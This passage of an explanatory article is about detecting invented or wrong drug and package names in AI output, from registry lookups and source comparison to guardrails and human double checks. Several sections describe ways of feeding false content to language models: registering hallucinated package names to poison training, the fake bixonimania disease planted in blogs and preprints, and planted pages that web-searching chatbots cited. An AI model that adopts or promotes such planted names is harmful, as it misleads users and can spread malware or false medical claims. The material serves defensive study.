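loss = *L*(listed) + 1.25 × *L*(unlisted) + *L*(other)

The first part falls as the model assigns more probability to names on the list, and the second falls as it assigns less to names not on the list. The third discourages changes to everything else.

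The share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 27.8% to 6.1% in a 16-billion-parameter one. The smaller model's average score on coding tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The team trained the models on 20 prompts chosen because they provoked invented names, then tested them on 40 rewordings of those prompts. The effect therefore survives rewording, but the results don't show how well it carries over to unrelated tasks.

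If an attacker registers an invented name before the team saves its copy of the list, the lookup in step 2 finds the name and the training in step 3 makes the model suggest it more often. Churilov reports that Spracklen and colleagues recognise this risk, known as oracle poisoning. An ordinary lookup would only let the malicious name through, but this training would promote it to everyone who uses the model. The model could also keep suggesting the name after PyPI removes the package.

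Developers could avoid promoting false entries by suppressing unlisted names without rewarding listed ones. But in the smaller model this left 12.4% of names invented, compared with 2.6% for the full method. Churilov's figure of about 1% of names registered in six months suggests that the conditions for poisoning are rare. Nobody has measured how much a few false entries would change a trained model.

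### How drug names get reviewed

Adding an invented drug to an official list is much harder. A manufacturer that wants an international nonproprietary name has to give WHO information about a real substance. Experts check the proposed name against existing ones and make sure its stem fits the substance. WHO then publishes the proposal and allows four months for objections before it recommends the name.

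The US FDA reviews a prescription drug's brand name before the drug goes on sale. Its software scores how closely the proposed name resembles existing names in spelling and sound. Staff also read or listen to simulated prescriptions to test whether they mistake the new name for another drug.

The review cannot prevent every confusion. The FDA accepted the name Brintellix for an antidepressant, but prescribers and pharmacists confused it with Brilinta, a drug that prevents blood clots. In 2016 the manufacturer renamed the antidepressant Trintellix.

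An official name also doesn't mean that a pharmacy can supply the drug. Substances often get a nonproprietary name while still in clinical trials, and many never reach the market. To check whether a doctor can prescribe a drug, a hospital needs a list of marketed products or its own stock list.

### Bixonimania and web search

Diseases have curated lists too, such as WHO's International Classification of Diseases. But many chatbots rely on web pages, from their training data or a live search. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested how easily an invented disease could spread this way. In early 2024, her team made up bixonimania, a condition that supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids after exposure to blue light from screens.

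The team planted the name in two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post work before peer review. They left obvious clues that it was fake. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the university does not exist, and the methods section says the entire paper is made up. The abstract of the second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), contains no such warning and describes an ordinary-looking trial in which half of 50 participants received twelve hours of blue light a day for four weeks.

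Chatbots soon presented the invented disease as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. KevinMD's *AI medical misinformation fooled every major chatbot* (2026) adds Perplexity to the list. Some answers were to questions that didn't mention the name. Osmanovic Thunström said that chatbots first suggested more common causes, such as allergies and conjunctivitis, and suggested bixonimania only after ruling those out.

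The blog posts alone may have been enough to produce Copilot's answer, which KevinMD dates to 13 April 2024, before the first preprint appeared on 26 April. KevinMD's dates may be unreliable, though, because it also says the paper came out on 15 March, which is closer to the date of the first blog post.

A real study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), then cited the fake one and described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. It appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and Osmanovic Thunström believes that it made the disease look more credible to language models. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026 because of three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and the authors disagree with the decision (*Retraction*,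 2026).

A check for fabricated references would probably have accepted the citation, because the preprint existed even though the disease it described did not. A lookup in a curated disease list would presumably have found nothing, since nobody can add a disease to such a list by writing a blog post. A web search can return a false entry once the search engine has indexed the page.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on newer systems. The researchers wrote 56 web pages on topics with little or no reliable information online and asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each one. The planted page appeared in 31% of answers, usually as a cited source. Only 26.8% of the content that the systems cited or used came with a warning. Sceptical wording in the question helped only slightly, if at all.

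The website's visibility made a large difference to how often the planted page appeared in answers. The team put 20 pages on an established site, submitted 21 on new sites to Google by hand, and left 15 on new sites for search engines to discover. The planted page appeared in 42.3% of answers for the first two groups combined. Since the overall rate was 31%, this implies that the other 15 pages hardly ever appeared. Submitting a page to Google is easy, so this barrier is much lower than a review by WHO or the FDA.

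Only about a fifth of the 56 topics were newly coined terms such as "Algorithmic Sanctuary Zones". The others included conspiracy theories and false claims about real events, so the 31% rate covers more than invented names. The result still shows that a pipeline should not accept a drug or disease as real just because a chatbot with web search can describe it and cite a page.

### Real drugs that are missing

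Careful review keeps invented names out, but it also delays or excludes some real ones. A lookup can wrongly flag several kinds of drug:

- **New drugs.** A registry with monthly updates may lack a new medicine for weeks, and a hospital's own copy may be older still.
- **Foreign drugs.** A US registry may not cover products sold only abroad, such as nimotuzumab, which Parry and colleagues could not match.
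- **Compounded drugs.** A pharmacist sometimes mixes a medicine for one patient. The mixture may have no entry of its own, although its ingredients usually do.
- **Investigational drugs.** Drugs in trials may have only a company code. The cancer drug pembrolizumab, for example, was first known as MK-3475.
- **Renamed drugs.** Early papers on pembrolizumab call it lambrolizumab, so a registry without the older name would flag a correct reading of those papers.

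Checking more sources reduces these false alarms, since a trial database may list an investigational drug and a foreign registry may list an imported one. But software that accepts a name found in any source is only as strict as the source where it is easiest to get a name listed. Adding a general web search to find rare drugs would also make the software accept names like bixonimania. The software should report where it found each name, so that a match on a blog counts for less than a match in an official drug list.

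### Dates, sources and warnings on entries

A dated snapshot, which is a copy of a registry saved on a known day, cannot contain names that people registered later, but it becomes outdated. Earlier versions of Churilov's study used lists from 2025, which lacked all 25 names that people registered after the models had suggested them. Of the 2,464 names that Churilov checked again, the lists also lacked 161 that were already in the registries when the models answered. At least one of the 161 was an npm placeholder for removed malware rather than a usable package. Even so, the lists wrongly flagged far more existing packages than the 25 later registrations they kept out.

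Comparing creation dates in the live registries, as Churilov did, avoids both problems in an audit of old answers. In everyday use, almost every listed package predates the new answer, so the comparison flags almost nothing. A pipeline could flag packages created after the model's training data ended, because a model without web access could not have learned about them. This variant is untested and would miss names that attackers registered before that cutoff.

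Provenance is a record of who added an entry and what evidence supports it. The coding agent in *Names Can Hurt* uses a related check that rates registry details, the same one that often flagged Pillow's import name. When a name fails, the agent asks the model to try again, and it stops once every name passes. This could favour a malicious package with a convincing record. Provenance can also be invented. The bixonimania preprints named an author and a university, both made up, so software would have had to verify those too.

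A status field marks an entry as withdrawn, retracted or malicious, but it helps only after someone has noticed the problem and only if the software reads the field. The page for the second bixonimania preprint, credited to the invented authors Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), now warns of fabricated content. The server posted the preprint on 6 May 2024 and withdrew it on 10 April 2026, so a status check would have found nothing wrong for 23 months. An audit used OSV records to identify the 23 former malware names, which shows that status data can identify known dangers, but the audit did not test a working safeguard.

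A minimum-age setting makes software wait before it accepts a new entry. Several package managers offer one, including pnpm and Yarn since September 2025, pip since January 2026 and npm since February 2026, according to Willison (2026). Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating packages, waits three days by default. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 attacks between 2018 and 2026, which found that a waiting period could have blocked most of the short-lived malicious releases.

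Those attacks involved malicious versions of popular packages, which the registries often removed within hours. An invented package may have few users, so its malware could go unnoticed for longer, and an attacker can register the name and wait out the delay. Nobody has tested how well a three-day delay works against slopsquatting. For drugs, a minimum age would mostly add false alarms, because official review already makes invented entries unlikely and the newest medicines are among those a registry is most likely to lack.

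## Comparing the output with its source

Even a registry with no false entries would accept nifedipine in place of ibuprofen, because both drugs exist. Source comparison can catch this error. It checks the names in an output against those in the document, recording or order that the output is supposed to reflect, in three steps:

1. Software finds the drug names in the source and in the output.
2. It converts each name to a standard form, so that a brand name and its generic name count as the same drug.
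3. It flags every drug that appears on one side only.

The second step matters, as it does in a registry lookup, because one drug can go by many names. *RxNorm for drug name normalization* lists 12 names used in reports to the FDA for a single combination of aspirin and oxycodone. Software that compared the raw text would treat each name as a different drug.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor and a patient discuss four drugs: Tylenol, ibuprofen, amoxicillin and lisinopril, which lowers blood pressure. The AI scribe's note lists acetaminophen, nifedipine, amoxicillin and dimicillin. Acetaminophen is the ingredient of Tylenol, so the second step treats those two names as a match. The rest of the comparison looks like this:

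| Drug | In the conversation | In the note | Source comparison | Registry lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acetaminophen (Tylenol) | Yes | Yes | No flag | No flag |
| Amoxicillin | Yes | Yes | No flag | No flag |
| Ibuprofen | Yes | No | Flag | Not looked up |
| Nifedipine | No | Yes | Flag | No flag |
| Lisinopril | Yes | No | Flag | Not looked up |
| Dimicillin | No | Yes | Flag | Flag |

The note replaces ibuprofen with nifedipine, omits lisinopril, and includes dimicillin, a drug that does not exist. Comparing the note with its source catches all three errors, but a registry lookup catches only dimicillin. The lookup starts from the names in the note, so it cannot detect a drug that the note omits.

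The comparison raises four flags for the three faults and does not show which flags come from the same fault. Based on the flags alone, dimicillin might have replaced lisinopril, and someone has to read both texts to find out whether it did.

Comparing names also misses errors in what the note says about a drug. If the patient stopped taking amoxicillin last year and the note lists it as a current medicine, the name appears in both the record and the note, so the check flags nothing. It can't catch a wrong dose either, or a drug the patient is allergic to that the note records as prescribed. The check is even weaker when the source is long. A hospital record may mention dozens of drugs, so a wrong drug in the note is more likely to appear in the record for an unrelated reason.

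Most failures may happen before the comparison, when the software identifies drug names. *An end-to-end hybrid algorithm for automated medication discrepancy detection* describes a 2015 system that compared clinical notes with prescriptions. The system missed 397 discrepancies that human annotators had found. In about 68% of these, it had not recognised the drug name in the note, often because the name was an abbreviation (such as "abx" for antibiotics), a misspelling or an uncommon product. In another 9.1%, it had matched the name to a similar but different drug, for example by confusing methylprednisolone with prednisolone.

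### Translating drug-safety reports

The best-known test of checking a language model's drug names against the source text comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects after they go on sale. Drug companies receive reports of suspected side effects from all over the world, and most safety staff need a Japanese report translated into English before they can assess it. A wrong drug name in the translation would link the side effect to the wrong product.

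Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested a model on this task in *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*. *Scientific Reports* published a journal version in July 2025. The team, mainly from the drug company GSK and from Harvard, trained three models on 131,037 case reports in Japanese, Spanish, French and German, along with general translation examples. They chose mt5-xl, which was far better than the other two at predicting the English text of unseen reports.

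The evaluation used 210 Japanese reports from a 20-year period, split evenly between vaccines, general medicines and specialised products such as cancer drugs. Two bilingual experts first reviewed the existing human translation of each report to establish a reliable reference. Two safety experts then independently compared the model's translation with that reference, and a senior expert settled any disagreements.

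The experts found a wrong drug name or wrong drug information in 127 translations (60%, although the article's text gives 59%). This category covers more than names, so the share with a wrong name may be lower. The experts judged only 73 translations (35%) clinically accurate. An earlier pilot had much better results, with drug errors in 2 of 20 translations and 16 of the 20 acceptable overall.

### The MISMATCH check and "never events"

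Hakim and colleagues argue that AI output should never get through if a drug name appears in the source or the translation but not in both. They call such an error a "never event". Health services in the US and the UK use this term for a serious, wholly preventable incident that they regard as unacceptable, and that usually leads to a full investigation. The article's examples include a severe allergic reaction to a drug that the patient should not have received.

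Their check, called MISMATCH, searches both texts for terms from GSK's own drug dictionary, which links brand names to generic names, and from MedDRA, an international vocabulary with about 28,000 preferred terms for symptoms, diagnoses and other medical events. If a term in one text has no counterpart in the other, the system is meant to take the report out of normal processing until software or a person has resolved the difference. The team calls MISMATCH a "hard" guardrail because its result is either pass or fail, whereas a "soft" guardrail gives a degree of doubt.

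To test MISMATCH, the team picked 20 of the 210 cases at random. The check flagged every drug name that the human reviewers had classed as "spontaneously hallucinated". This is encouraging, but 20 cases are too few to show that the error can never get through. Suppose each case contained one such name. A check with a miss rate of *m* would catch all 20 with a probability of

(1 − *m*)²⁰

This probability is still 5% when *m* is about 14%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%. If the cases contained only five such names, the limit would be 45%. To show a miss rate below 0.1%, the team would have needed to catch every one of about 3,000 names.

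The check also produced false alarms, at least for side effects. The team ran it on the human translations, where nearly every term should have had a counterpart, and many cases still had a high proportion of unmatched side-effect terms. Hakim and colleagues suggest this happened because descriptions of side effects contain more ordinary words than drug names do. Translators can phrase "felt sick" in more ways than "metformin".

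### How a faulty name gets through

MISMATCH recognises a drug only if its name is in the dictionary, so it misses some misspellings. Suppose the source mentions metformin, and the translation has "metformin" in one sentence and "metfornin" in another. The software finds metformin on both sides and ignores "metfornin", which is not in the dictionary, so it raises no flag. If "metfornin" were the only mention in the translation, the metformin in the source would have no counterpart and the check would catch the error. In their test, Hakim and colleagues found misspellings that were missed because the correct name also appeared, and they did not solve the problem.

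A check that searches for listed drug names can miss a fabricated name because it isn't on the list. If the model replaced a real drug with "dimicillin", the check would flag the real drug as missing. But if the model added "dimicillin" to an otherwise correct translation, the two lists of drugs would match and the report would pass. In the worked example, this kind of check would flag ibuprofen, nifedipine and lisinopril, but not dimicillin.

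The names that MISMATCH caught in the 20 cases were therefore presumably either real drugs that the source did not mention or invented names that had replaced a real drug. The perfect score is little evidence of how well MISMATCH catches nonexistent drugs that a model adds without replacing a real one.

### Two uncertainty scores

Hakim and colleagues also built two soft guardrails that estimate the model's uncertainty. One checks whole documents and is meant to keep unsuitable text out of the system. It represents each document as a list of numbers taken from the model's processing, then measures the distance to the most similar reports in the training data. A document far from all of them is probably not a side-effect report.

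The team tested this score on genuine reports and 25 other texts, including 14 Japanese Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.80, meaning an unsuitable text would score higher than a genuine report about 80% of the time. The score can help filter out an encyclopaedia article, but it does not check the names in the translation.

The other score works on individual tokens. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the score is the entropy of those probabilities:

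*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The entropy is zero if the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more options. The software highlights the 10%, 5% and 1% of tokens with the highest entropy so that a reviewer can check those passages first.

Highlighting high-entropy passages would help only if the model were less certain when it made mistakes. But average entropy was higher in translations that the experts judged clinically accurate than in inaccurate ones, and higher in those with correct drug information than in those without it. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model may have been most confident in the cases it was most likely to get wrong. They still think entropy could be a useful signal, but a reviewer who concentrated on the highlighted passages might overlook the worst errors.

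The test was also too coarse to show whether entropy is high or low at the invented name itself. It averaged the entropy over a whole report, and a drug name takes up only a few of the hundreds of tokens.

Entropy could fail there too, because it can be higher for a harmless choice of wording than for an invented drug. In the earlier example of constrained decoding, the model had written "di" and gave "mi", the next part of "dimicillin", a probability of 0.90. With the other options at 0.06, 0.01 and 0.03, the entropy is about 0.6 bits. If a model instead gives "took" and "received" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit, although either word would be fine.

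Semantic entropy tries to correct for this. The model answers several times, software groups the answers by meaning, and the score measures how far the meanings differ. "Took" and "received" would then count as the same answer. The method is expensive because it needs many answers, and Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found a cheaper one that worked better. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations while it writes and estimates how likely each token is to belong to an unsupported name, date or citation:

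*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *w* and *b* are learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A name's score is the highest score among its tokens. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version that also slightly adjusted the model reached 0.90.

These figures rest on imperfect labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which searched the web to decide which entities were real. In a test with planted errors, it found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probe also learned to detect conflicts with general knowledge, so it might not flag nifedipine in a note about a patient who takes ibuprofen. Like constrained decoding, it needs access to the model's internals.

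### Newer models and newer comparisons

The error rates in the GSK and Harvard study are out of date, because the mt5-xl model dates from around 2020 and has a few billion parameters. Current models copy drug names far more reliably, at least when the source is clear. Awan and Raza (2026), in *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write letters asking an insurer to pay for a treatment. Each model wrote one letter for each of 45 fictional patients, and the evaluation found no clinical hallucinations in the 135 letters.

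By the same calculation as for MISMATCH, the true share of letters with an invention could still be as high as 2.2%. The task was also easy in that the models mostly had to copy the drug, the dose and all earlier treatments from tidy text in the prompt. By contrast, a scribe has to work from speech, and a translation model has to convert each name from another script.

The scoring software in this study needed more correction than the letters. A manual audit changed 62 of its judgements, all in the letter's favour, because the software had searched for overly specific wording. It rejected "right heart catheterization" where the case used the abbreviation "RHC". It also found "lol" inside the name of the heart drug carvedilol and counted it as informal language. A comparison tool that searches for strings this way would also find the antidepressant citalopram inside escitalopram, a separate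 product, and could miss a swap between the two. Matching whole words avoids that error.

Newer systems often use a language model to make the comparison, so they can check statements as well as names. *CuraView* (2026) compares discharge summaries, which hospitals write when patients leave, with the patients' records. In 25 summaries written by the medical model Meditron-7B, it flagged 45 of 154 sentences and classed 38 of those as invented facts. No doctor checked the flags, so some of the 45 may be false alarms.

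*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) makes a similar comparison, with a doctor's account of the hospital stay as the only permitted source. In one version, a single model looks for unsupported statements in the summary. In another, a panel of models divides the work, and one in the role of a pharmacist checks medications, doses, routes and frequencies. The pharmacist's check covers errors that a comparison of drug names would miss. But the models are told to look only for statements that the source does not support, so a drug missing from the summary would not count as an error. A hospital that wants to catch omissions has to run the comparison in both directions.

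Strict comparison can also flag correct text. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) argues that many studies of AI-written notes count legitimate clinical inference as hallucination, because they require every statement to appear in the source. Suppose a patient mentions "my water tablet", and the scribe writes "furosemide" because the patient's record lists it. A check against the conversation alone would flag furosemide as unsupported. Adding the medication list to the source removes the false alarm, but it also makes a wrong name more likely to match something in the source.

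The results depend heavily on how much inference a reviewer allows, as Fox and colleagues showed with strict and lenient reviews of scribes' notes. Drug names leave less room for judgement than most other parts of a note, so simply comparing names may be more consistent than asking a model whether the source supports each sentence.

### Bar-code scanning at the bedside

Hospitals have long used source comparison for physical drugs. Before giving a medicine, a nurse scans the bar codes on the package and the patient's wristband. The software compares both with the order and warns the nurse if they do not match. In the Vanderbilt case, a scan would have compared a vial of vecuronium with an order for midazolam.

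*Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon, Keohane and colleagues, 2010) reports a study at a US teaching hospital that was introducing bar-code scanning together with an electronic record of the drugs given. Observers watched nurses give 14,041 doses on units with and without the system.

| Measure | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in giving drugs, apart from timing | 11.5% | 6.8% |
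| Errors with the potential to harm the patient, apart from timing | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Errors in transcribing orders | 6.1% | 0% |

The study compared units before and after the change and did not assign them at random, so other improvements in the hospital could have contributed. The disappearance of transcription errors presumably came from the electronic record, which removed the need to copy orders by hand, rather than from scanning. Still, errors in giving drugs fell by about 41%, which is stronger evidence from real use than exists for any of the checks on AI output.

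*Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) summarises four systematic reviews, which suggest that barcode scanning may reduce errors involving the wrong drug, dose, route or patient but has little effect on errors of timing. Results differed considerably between the underlying studies, most of which came from the US. British hospitals more often use medicines that patients bring from home, and these may carry a different manufacturer's barcode from the hospital's own stock. The software then has to match both codes to the same drug, just as a text comparison has to match Tylenol to acetaminophen.

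Some of the variation probably comes from nurses who do not scan as intended. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) covers 5,793 doses observed in Dutch hospitals that used scanning. Staff worked around the procedure in 66% of cases, most often by not scanning at all or by not scanning the patient because the patient had no wristband. The odds of an error were about three times as high when staff used a workaround.

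That figure does not prove that the workarounds caused the errors, since a busy shift could lead to both. Most of the errors (78%) were doses the patient did not receive. Drugs that nobody had ordered made up 8%, and these errors most resemble a wrong name in an AI's output.

Staff often have practical reasons for a workaround. *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*, in Today's Hospitalist, describes an analysis by Koppel and colleagues of nearly 308,000 doses, which identified 31 causes of workarounds. These included missing or unreadable bar codes, failing batteries and unreliable wireless connections. Some nurses attached copies of patients' bar codes to computer carts or supply cabinets because this was faster than scanning wristbands. The software then compared the drug with the right order but could no longer check whether the right patient was in the bed.

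In *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use*, a nurse described detaching the scanner from its computer at night and leaving the noisy cart outside, so as not to wake patients. The comparison still ran, but any warning appeared on a screen the nurse could not see. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, reports that staff found it disruptive to discover a prescribing error at the bedside, when they were about to give the drug. Comparing an AI's note with the conversation before the doctor signs it can avoid this problem.

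### Checking a drug against the patient's diagnoses

An indication is a condition that a drug treats. An indication alert appears when a clinician orders a drug and the patient's record contains no condition that would explain it, as when someone orders metformin for a patient without recorded diabetes. The source here is the patient's list of diagnoses, which doesn't need to mention the drug.

Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry*, studied 127,458 such alerts at a Chicago hospital and its clinics between 2006 and 2012. The hospital had introduced them to keep its lists of diagnoses complete. The researchers wanted to know how often an alert also made a clinician notice that the drug was wrong. They counted an intercepted error only if four things were true:

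- The clinician abandoned the order after the alert.
- The same clinician ordered another drug for the same patient within five minutes.
- The two names were similar in spelling or sound.
- Neither of two reviewers found a plausible reason for the first drug in the patient's record.

This left 176 confusions that the alerts had caught, or about one for every 724 alerts. The same group had earlier found that the alerts also caught orders for the wrong patient, about one for every 4,000 alerts.

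The rate was lower for mix-ups between different drugs. In 100 of the 176 cases, the clinician had chosen inhaled fluticasone, an asthma medicine, instead of the nasal spray with the same ingredient. Without fluticasone, the rate falls to about 0.6 per 1,000. The rate also varied greatly between drugs. For nitroprusside, which hospitals rarely use, 6 of 19 alerts stopped a clinician who wanted nitroglycerin. For simvastatin, a common cholesterol drug, one of 13,625 alerts caught an error.

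Many of the remaining alerts were still useful because they led clinicians to add a missing diagnosis. But a hospital that introduced the alerts only to catch wrong names would find the yield harder to justify. The number of errors the alerts failed to stop is unknown, because clinicians could dismiss an alert with one click and the study counted only the orders they changed.

With this method, nobody has to predict which names people will confuse. Of the 39 pairs in the study, 36 were missing from the most widely used list of confusing drug names. The alert depends on the patient's condition, so it works equally well if the two names look nothing alike. It could therefore catch a speech recogniser's error that no clinician would make.

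Nifedipine is a calcium channel blocker, one of the drug classes that triggered alerts in Chicago. If the scribe's note led to an order for nifedipine instead of ibuprofen, an alert would appear for a patient with no recorded high blood pressure or similar condition. If the patient's record did list high blood pressure, the wrong drug would match it and trigger no alert. "Dimicillin" would also trigger no alert, because the system has no list of conditions linked to that name.

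The Chicago alerts could also introduce false diagnoses into patients' records. They offered likely diagnoses and added the one the clinician selected to the record. A hurried doctor who ordered nifedipine by mistake could click on high blood pressure, and that false diagnosis would make the wrong drug look right. Galanter and colleagues recommend alerts only for drugs with few, well-documented uses. For drugs with many uses, the software can hardly distinguish a mistaken order from a valid one whose reason wasn't recorded.

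### When the source is missing or wrong

When a model answers from memory, a developer has no source to compare the answer with. For example, a doctor who asks a chatbot which drug treats a rare infection hasn't given it a document containing the right name. *Confident but unsupported*, which tests models on questions about liver damage from drugs, warns that a model without access to evidence may treat the absence of evidence as reassurance. A developer can have the model search for documents first and then compare the answer with them. But the comparison is only as reliable as the documents, and one of the bixonimania preprints would have supported an answer that treated bixonimania as real.

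The source can also contain errors, and a comparison won't catch those that the output repeats. If Whisper writes "hyperactivated antibiotics" in a transcript and the scribe copies it into the note, the note matches the transcript and the comparison finds no discrepancy. In the GSK and Harvard study, the second group of experts found contradictions in the source text of 30 of the 210 cases, although the bilingual reviewers had found them in only one.

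Bar-code scanning has the same limit. If a doctor orders the wrong drug, the scan confirms only that the nurse is holding the drug ordered. According to Healthcare IT News' *Bar code tech and eMAR significantly reduce medication errors*, Poon and colleagues saw scanning as a defence against slips in carrying out a plan, and order-entry software as the better defence against a bad plan.

The comparison should therefore use the earliest record, which for an AI scribe is the audio. If the vendor has kept the recording, one inexpensive way to do this is to run the speech recogniser twice and compare the transcripts, as Koenecke and colleagues did with Whisper.

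## Checks made by people

If a vendor deletes the recording of a consultation, the memory of the people in the room is the only source left for checking the note. The makers of AI scribes rely on that memory. Fox and colleagues note that the usual reassurance about these products is that a clinician signs every note. Hospitals used human checks against wrong drugs and doses long before AI, and studies of those checks give some idea of how many errors a careful reader catches.

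### The independent double check

In an independent double check of a medicine, a second nurse has to work out the drug and dose from the original order before hearing the first nurse's answer. In what researchers call a primed check, the first nurse instead asks, "Can you check that this is 5 milligrams of morphine?", so the second nurse expects that drug and dose and is more likely to see them.

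The difference can be large. Suppose each nurse, working alone, misses 20% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of the time. But if the second nurse is primed, and so misses 80% of the errors that got past the first, the pair misses 0.20 × 0.80 = 16%. Even unprimed nurses will do worse than 4% if something misleads both, such as an illegible order.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies that compared double with single checks or recorded how often nurses double-checked. The largest was a 1992 trial in an Australian unit for older patients, which covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. Nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. The trial relied on patients' charts and voluntary incident reports,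 so it probably missed many errors. Error rates also fell on all the wards during the trial. According to Schwappach and colleagues, the trial's researchers doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

Another trial had 43 pairs of nurses treat a simulated patient, with a wrong drug and a wrong dose planted among the medicines. All the nurses who double-checked caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% of those who checked alone. For the wrong dose, the figures were 33% and 9%. But the double-checking group gave insulin and the other group gave midazolam, and nurses may be more careful with insulin anyway.

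Koyama and colleagues rated only three of the 13 studies as good, and only two of those compared error rates. In one, based on 1,058 observed doses in a Finnish hospital, double checks were associated with 56% lower odds of an error. The other was the simulation, and they did not count its result as significant. No study measured harm to patients, and the reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* accepts that good studies are scarce but argues that hospitals should still use double checks judiciously.

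The best observational evidence comes from *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), in which Westbrook and colleagues watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did a primed check for 92.5% of those and an independent check for 1.0% (36 doses). The rest had an incomplete check or none.

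Where policy required double-checking, it made no significant difference to errors (odds ratio 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The study shows that primed checks add little, but it included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell much about whether those work.

Nurses could choose whether to double-check the other 1,577 doses, and they did so for 26.3%. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the doses they double-checked. Perhaps nurses checked more attentively when they had their own reason to ask for help. They were also more likely to choose a double check when they were not multitasking, and not multitasking could have reduced errors by itself.

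Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If double checks prevented errors at the rate in the 1992 trial, 0.86 per 1,000 doses, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of checking. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different hospitals more than 20 years apart.

### Why the second check is rarely independent

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, ten on why nurses skip or share the double-check and four on how to improve it. The main obstacles were interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Nurses also skipped the check when they knew the drug or the patient well, and some junior nurses hesitated to challenge senior ones.

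Nurses at a British children's hospital completed 11 of the 15 steps in the double check at least 90% of the time. They were most likely to skip the step that takes the most thought, and calculated the dose independently in only 30% of cases. Signatures from both nurses therefore don't show that both calculated the dose.

People take similar shortcuts in simulations. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff gave opioids in a room with planted hazards and completed a median of one of the seven double-check items. Only 55% noticed that the drug had the wrong strength or form.

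A second checker can also make the first less careful. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals, and 49% agreed that a double check means shared responsibility. Some nurses (15%) said that they sometimes relied too much on the second person, and 30% said that some colleagues did. Most (83%) were confident of detecting every important inconsistency in medications, although 45% agreed that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check.

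Zhao and colleagues found some support for training combined with visual reminders, feedback, and bar-code audits, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. A hospital in Hong Kong has tried appointing senior emergency nurses as checkers for high-risk drugs. For *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* (2026), Lau, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 26 nurses there, who said checkers were hard to find at night and patients' relatives often interrupted them. The hospital requires checkers to have five years' emergency experience, but 3 of the 15 in the study had less. The team reports from separate work that designated checkers were more likely than randomly chosen ones to complete the whole check.

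A doctor who signs an AI-written note is primed by the draft, because it supplies the answer before the doctor has recalled what happened. To make the check independent, the doctor could, before opening the draft, list the drugs discussed during the visit, and software could compare that list with the drugs in the draft. For a visit with one or two prescriptions, this would take the doctor a few seconds.

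### Pharmacists and read-back

A pharmacist checks whether the drug, dose and directions in an order make sense for the patient, and whether the pills in the bottle are the ones prescribed. Patient Safety Solutions cites studies of community pharmacies in which a second check found an error in 2.6% to 4.2% of cases. Roughly half of these errors were potentially significant. The figures count only the errors that the checkers found, so they don't show what share was missed.

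Measuring a miss rate requires an experiment in which the researchers know every error. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 US pharmacists to accept or reject filled bottles by comparing an image of each with an image of the correct pill. Without AI help, the pharmacists accepted 18.8% of the wrongly filled bottles (the miss rate) and rejected 5.4% of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). The task was quiet, with one question and both images on screen. A pharmacist in a community pharmacy, which dispenses about 1,215 prescriptions a week on average, also serves customers and answers the telephone.

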